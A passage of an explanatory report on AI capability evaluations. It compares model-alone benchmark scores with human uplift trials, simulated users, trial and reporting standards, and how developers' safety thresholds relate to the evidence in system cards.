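| Training users | Poor prompting and misplaced trust | 71%, compared with 43% without the model (LUMS) | Physicians only, all of them trained | Unknown, because no trial isolated the effect of training |

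## What capability evaluations should measure

Before releasing a model, developers run capability evaluations, which test what the model can do or help people do. When the model scores high alone but novices using it score much lower, the developer has to decide which result to act on. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, lists human uplift studies as a separate kind of evaluation, alongside tests of agents, professional-level skill and how a model tends to behave. People disagree about how much weight each kind deserves.

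### Three views

One view is that the model's score alone is the right measure of capability. A trial with novices measures how well people use a model now, but people will get better at using it and other companies will build better interfaces. If a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it usually can't take them back. An evaluator who relied on today's novices would then have underestimated what later users could do with the model.

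Paskov and colleagues report that experts who run uplift studies worry about the same problem, because users' skills change as the technology does. Human trials are also much slower than benchmarks. The Oxford trial, for example, collected its data in autumn 2024 and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026.

But the model's own score can change after release too, as people find better prompts and tools for it. This view also assumes that users will eventually match the model's score, which may take years or never happen.

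A second view is that evaluators should measure uplift, because a model causes harm only through what people do with it. Bean and colleagues recommend testing medical chatbots with real users before public release, partly because scores on an exam benchmark predicted users' results poorly. They gave their three models 236 medical licensing questions from the MedQA dataset, chosen to match the conditions in their ten scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the matching questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

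Uplift can mislead too. A small uplift may only mean that the interface was bad or that the participants didn't try hard. Uplift also shrinks when the control group improves, even if the assisted novices are as capable as before. If the control group scored 35% and the assisted novices 40%, the uplift would be just 5 points, even though four in ten assisted novices could do the task.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* defends the third view, that every study should test the model alone as well as both groups of people. This usually adds little to the cost, since recruiting and supervising people is the expensive part. Testing the model alone keeps evaluators from confusing its score with the score of the people using it, though it doesn't settle which score should decide a release.

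### Two models that change places

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on the same dangerous task, and the control group succeeds 10% of the time.

| Success in % | Control | Assisted novices | Model alone | Uplift | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 30 |
| Model B | 10 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 10 |

Model A could score higher than model B on a benchmark but provide less uplift to users. B might ask for missing facts, for instance, while A makes its answers hard to find in long replies or refuses more often.

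The benchmark ranking is a good reason to expect A to do better when no person is involved, or when the user pastes in the whole task and copies the answer. It doesn't show that A is more useful to novices who work the way these participants did.

The uplift ranking supports the claim that B, with this interface, currently helps people like these participants more than A does, but not the claim that A is safer to release. A's users covered 20 of the 50 points between the control group's score and the model's own score, or 40% of the distance, while B's users covered 75%. If a better interface let A's users cover 75% too, they would score 47.5% and overtake B's users without any change to model A.

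Whether either model is too dangerous depends on the threshold the evaluator sets. If unaided experts score 35%, both models on their own score higher than experts, but only B raises novices to expert level.

Establishing the uplift ranking also takes many participants. If each attempts the task once, a trial needs about 350 people per group for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 40% one at the usual significance level. Showing that A helps at all, by distinguishing 10% from 30%, takes only about 60 per group.

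Real studies have come close to this pattern. In the Oxford trial, Llama 3 was the best of the three models at naming a relevant condition when it worked alone, but GPT-4o's users named slightly more relevant conditions than Llama 3's users did, though that difference was small enough to be chance. In ChatBench the order stayed the same, but GPT-4o's 25-point lead over Llama-3.1-8b shrank to 9 points when people used the models, and to 5 when people first tried each question themselves. Chang and colleagues point out that the smaller gap could change which model a company chooses, since it might accept a slightly worse result from a small model that runs on the user's own device.

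### Why neither score limits the other

We can't safely treat model A's 60% as the most that novices could achieve with it, or their 30% as the least.

People can outscore the model because they sometimes know things it doesn't or ask a question in a way that gets a better answer. In ChatBench, GPT-4o's users were less accurate than the model on 57% of the questions and more accurate on 15%. Llama's users were less accurate on 39% and more accurate on 44%. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because each question had few human answers, but users clearly beat the model's average on some questions.

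The model's score also doesn't set an upper limit on what novices can achieve in physical tasks such as cell culture, which many novices in the laboratory trial completed and a chatbot alone could not.

The novices' score isn't a minimum either, because it depends partly on who the participants are. People who had used language models every day for years might score 45% with model A, while people with no training or little motivation might score 20%. A trial that begins with a course on prompting, or pays for right answers, may therefore overstate what an ordinary user would achieve.

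Researchers can't reliably calculate the assisted score from the other two, either. Chang and colleagues measured how well GPT-4o's and Llama's accuracy on each question predicted the accuracy of their users. The correlation was about 0.45, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is none. It would have been around 0.9 if users had simply reproduced the model's accuracy. The model's score was even worse at predicting how much people would improve with its help (about 0.26). A formula that used both the model's accuracy and that of unaided people reached only 0.55 to 0.63.

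Benchmark scores differ from users' accuracy partly because users usually don't question a model the way a benchmark does. Users asked nearly the original question, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of the conversations. Benchmarks can be more informative if they let models answer freely. Scores from free answers differed from users' average accuracy by 10 points on average, compared with 21 when the models could reply only with a letter.

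A low model score may still help rule out a danger. If a model fails nearly every written question about a task even with good prompts and tools, it probably can't teach a novice much about the task. A high score is weaker evidence that novices will succeed, because they still have to get the answer out of the model and use it. Developers could use benchmarks as a cheap first filter and save human trials for the models that score well. Evaluators would have to elicit the model's abilities well, or a capable model could score poorly just because of a poor prompt.

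### Can simulated users replace people?

Human trials would matter less if a language model could simulate the novice. Evaluators could then run thousands of conversations overnight whenever a new model came out.

Bean and colleagues tried this by replacing their participants with a language model. The model received a patient's scenario and the same two questions, consulted one of the three chatbots, and answered. They ran every combination of scenario and chatbot ten times, for 300 conversations.

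The simulated patients did much better than people. They chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for people, and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for people. They also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right level of care or all chose a wrong one.

A simulation that always overestimated people's scores could still be useful if it showed which scenarios they would find hard. Bean and colleagues tested this by fitting a line to the simulated and human scores. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another, people tended to as well. A slope of 0 would mean the simulated scores didn't help predict the human ones.

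| Chatbot | Slope for level of care | Slope for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (±0.25) | −0.01 (±0.34) |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 (±0.31) | −0.17 (±0.29) |
| Command R+ | 0.20 (±0.38) | −0.01 (±0.51) |

The slopes for level of care are low partly because the simulated scores were nearly always 0% or 100%, while the human scores varied less. This flattens the line even if the simulation ranks the scenarios correctly. Each line is also based on only ten scenarios. But for naming conditions, there was no sign of a relationship between simulated and human scores, so a developer could not have used the simulation to predict where real patients would go wrong.

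Chang and colleagues got better results by training the simulated user on real people's conversations with a chatbot. Their simulator, built on GPT-4o, writes an opening message to the chatbot and, after each reply, either submits an answer or writes another message. They trained it on conversations about 237 of the ChatBench questions and tested it on the other 159. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and people's accuracy on the test questions.

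| Method | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user without training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Training greatly improved the simulator. Before training, it predicted people's results less accurately than testing the model alone did, mainly because it didn't make human mistakes and so got too many questions right. After training, its predictions were clearly more accurate than the model-alone score for GPT-4o, but only slightly more accurate for Llama. Its predictions for individual questions were still off by 15 to 17 percentage points on average.

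The test was also fairly easy, because the new questions came from the same subjects, the chatbots were the same two models, and the people came from the same study. A simulator trained on maths questions might not imitate a novice in virology, and a developer would need conversations with real virology novices to find out. A strong model may be especially hard to train to imitate someone who doesn't know which facts matter, because it can identify those facts itself.

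Simulated users could still help developers learn more from each human trial. A developer might run one trial, train a simulator on the conversations, use it to compare twenty versions of an interface, and then test the best two on people. The developer would need to check the results again whenever the model or the task changed much.

### Standards for trials

If capability evaluations can't do without human participants, the trials that involve them need to be well designed. *Principles and Guidelines* offers 33 guidelines for such trials, based on practice in medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. They cover whether the test measures the right ability, whether access to the model caused the difference, whether the result applies to other people and settings, whether the statistics support it, and whether others can check it.

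Some of the guidelines would help explain a shortfall. Researchers should measure people's experience with AI before assigning them to groups, track how much they use the model, and keep chat logs or screen recordings. The interface should be the same in both groups apart from the AI, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of a better layout for the effect of the model.

For a new claim about the effect of AI, the guidelines call for a p-value below 0.005, while most fields accept 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if access to the model had no effect. The guidelines also recommend planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimate exists. A trial with two equal groups would need roughly 330 to 590 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

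Few trials are that large. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with the experts they interviewed in the summer of 2025, and the median study had 110 participants. Three had more than 1,000. Six were about biology, and seven tried to assess how much a model could help someone cause serious harm. The experts expected security or commercial concerns to keep three of the studies from ever being published.

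Romero-Severson and colleagues reject this emphasis on significance. After their pilot study at Los Alamos, they concluded that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, and that researchers should describe how AI changes what people do. They think regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

For improving an interface, a description of what happened to participants can be more useful than a test of statistical significance. Some participants were told to press a button that didn't exist, a problem no p-value would have revealed. But a company that has promised to add safeguards once a model gives novices enough help needs a yes-or-no answer about whether it has reached that point. With ten participants, the company can't tell a dangerous improvement from luck. A large trial can serve both purposes if it also keeps logs and interviews participants.

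*Principles and Guidelines* suggests comparing assisted people with people who have no AI, an older tool or a different AI system, but none of its 33 guidelines includes testing the model alone. A trial could therefore follow all of them without showing whether its participants would have done better by copying the model's answers. The framework is also new, and nobody has yet tested whether following it leads to better research.

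Changes to a model during a trial can cause problems even when the trial is large and careful. Paskov and colleagues rate this as the only problem on their list with little or no precedent in older kinds of trial. A drug stays the same throughout a study, but a company can update a chatbot without telling anyone. One solution is to keep a fixed version of the model available to researchers. They could then also test that same version without users, instead of comparing the results of people who used one model with the benchmark score of its successor.

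### Standards for reports

Readers of an evaluation usually see only the developer's report, often called a system card or model card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists what these reports should include about chemical and biological benchmarks. It asks developers to name the exact model version, explain how they elicited its answers, and state which safeguards were active. Developers who compare the model with people should also describe those people and how their test differed from the model's.

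Many unfair comparisons would fail this last requirement. In the biology study by Zhang and colleagues, for example, experts had much less time per question than novices. *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, which reviewed 115 comparisons between models and people, argues that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support claims of "super-human" performance.

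STREAM also asks what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. If the developer of model A had to answer before testing, it would have to say whether a 60% benchmark score is enough to conclude that novices are dangerous with the model, or whether it would wait for a trial. If it decided only after seeing both scores, it could pick the more convenient one.

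The standard also calls for predictions about the near future, which partly addresses the concern that users and interfaces will improve. For example, a developer could report that novices score 30% today and that it expects them to score 45% within a year, and readers could later check the forecast.

STREAM recommends that public reports leave out details that would help people misuse a model. These details would instead go to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which would confirm in the report that it had seen them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent reports with STREAM and argues that more public detail would let more experts suggest better methods.

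STREAM grades how clearly a developer reports a test, not whether the test was good. Its main criteria cover only benchmarks, and an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies. A developer could therefore report a benchmark perfectly and still have no evidence about novices.

### What developers promise and what they test

Developers' thresholds, the levels of capability at which they promise stronger safeguards, often refer to the people a model might help. OpenAI's, for instance, refers to "counterfactual" assistance to novices, meaning how much better they do than the same people could have done otherwise, so testing for it requires a control group. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic specifies in its thresholds how large the improvement has to be.

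An evaluation's result also depends on what the control group may use. Suppose a company compares each new model with whatever was already available, including its own previous model. If novices' success starts at 10% and five models in a row each raise it by 5 percentage points, each comparison shows only a small gain, but success has risen to 35%. Comparing every model with the same set of older tools would show the total increase.

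*Principles and Guidelines* criticises thresholds for being vague about who is being compared with whom. Many refer to increasing human abilities or automating expert work without specifying whether the people in the comparison have access to AI. In its system card for o1, OpenAI used "uplift" to mean improvement from one model version to the next, which involves no human participants.

The evidence in system cards doesn't always come from the kind of people the threshold describes. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an uplift trial in which PhD-level biologists worked on virology and plans for a biological catastrophe. Those with model access scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

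This trial measures uplift for trained biologists, not novices. It can help rule out a danger, because if the biologists can't produce a workable plan with the model, untrained people are unlikely to. But Anthropic can't use it to estimate how much a novice would gain, and beginners don't always gain the most. When OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2024 with 50 experts and 50 students, access raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant.

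OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.5 reports how models do alone on biology benchmarks. On ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8%, compared with 54% for experts. This result is some evidence of what the model knows, but applying it to a threshold about helping novices requires a further argument connecting that knowledge to the help novices would get. OpenAI may reasonably act on the benchmark alone, as long as it says that this is a precaution and not a measurement of uplift.

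Agents make it easier to infer what novices could do from a model's score on computer tasks. If an agent can finish the whole job after one simple instruction, a novice may need to do little more than install it. RAND's agents solved its hacking challenges this way, but researchers operated them. A developer could cheaply test whether novices would also succeed by giving the same agent to a few dozen of them.

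### Which claims need which arms

The table lists the minimum for each claim. Evaluators should randomly assign people to the groups being compared, give everyone the same tasks, and score all the work the same way.

| Claim | Arms needed | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do this task without a person | Model alone | A description of the prompts, tools and number of attempts |
| The model outperforms experts | Model alone; unaided experts | Similar time and resources for both, or a clear account of the differences |
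| Access to the model helps novices | Control group; assisted novices | A control group that really has no language model |
| Novices with the model reach expert level | Assisted novices; unaided experts | A control group too, if the claim is that the model got them there |
| Novices would do better by copying the model | Assisted novices; model alone | The same model version, and a task the novice could paste in |
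| A person and the model do better together than either alone | Control group; assisted novices; model alone | Enough participants to rule out luck |
| Model B helps novices more than model A | Novices assisted by A; novices assisted by B | The same interface, unless the claim is about the whole product |
| A new interface closes the shortfall | Novices with the old interface; novices with the new one; model alone | The same model in all three |
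| A novice can do this task with an agent | Novices who operate the agent themselves | A control group, if the claim is about uplift |
| Novices will not gain much more after release | No single trial is enough | Model alone with strong elicitation, and new trials as models, interfaces and users change |
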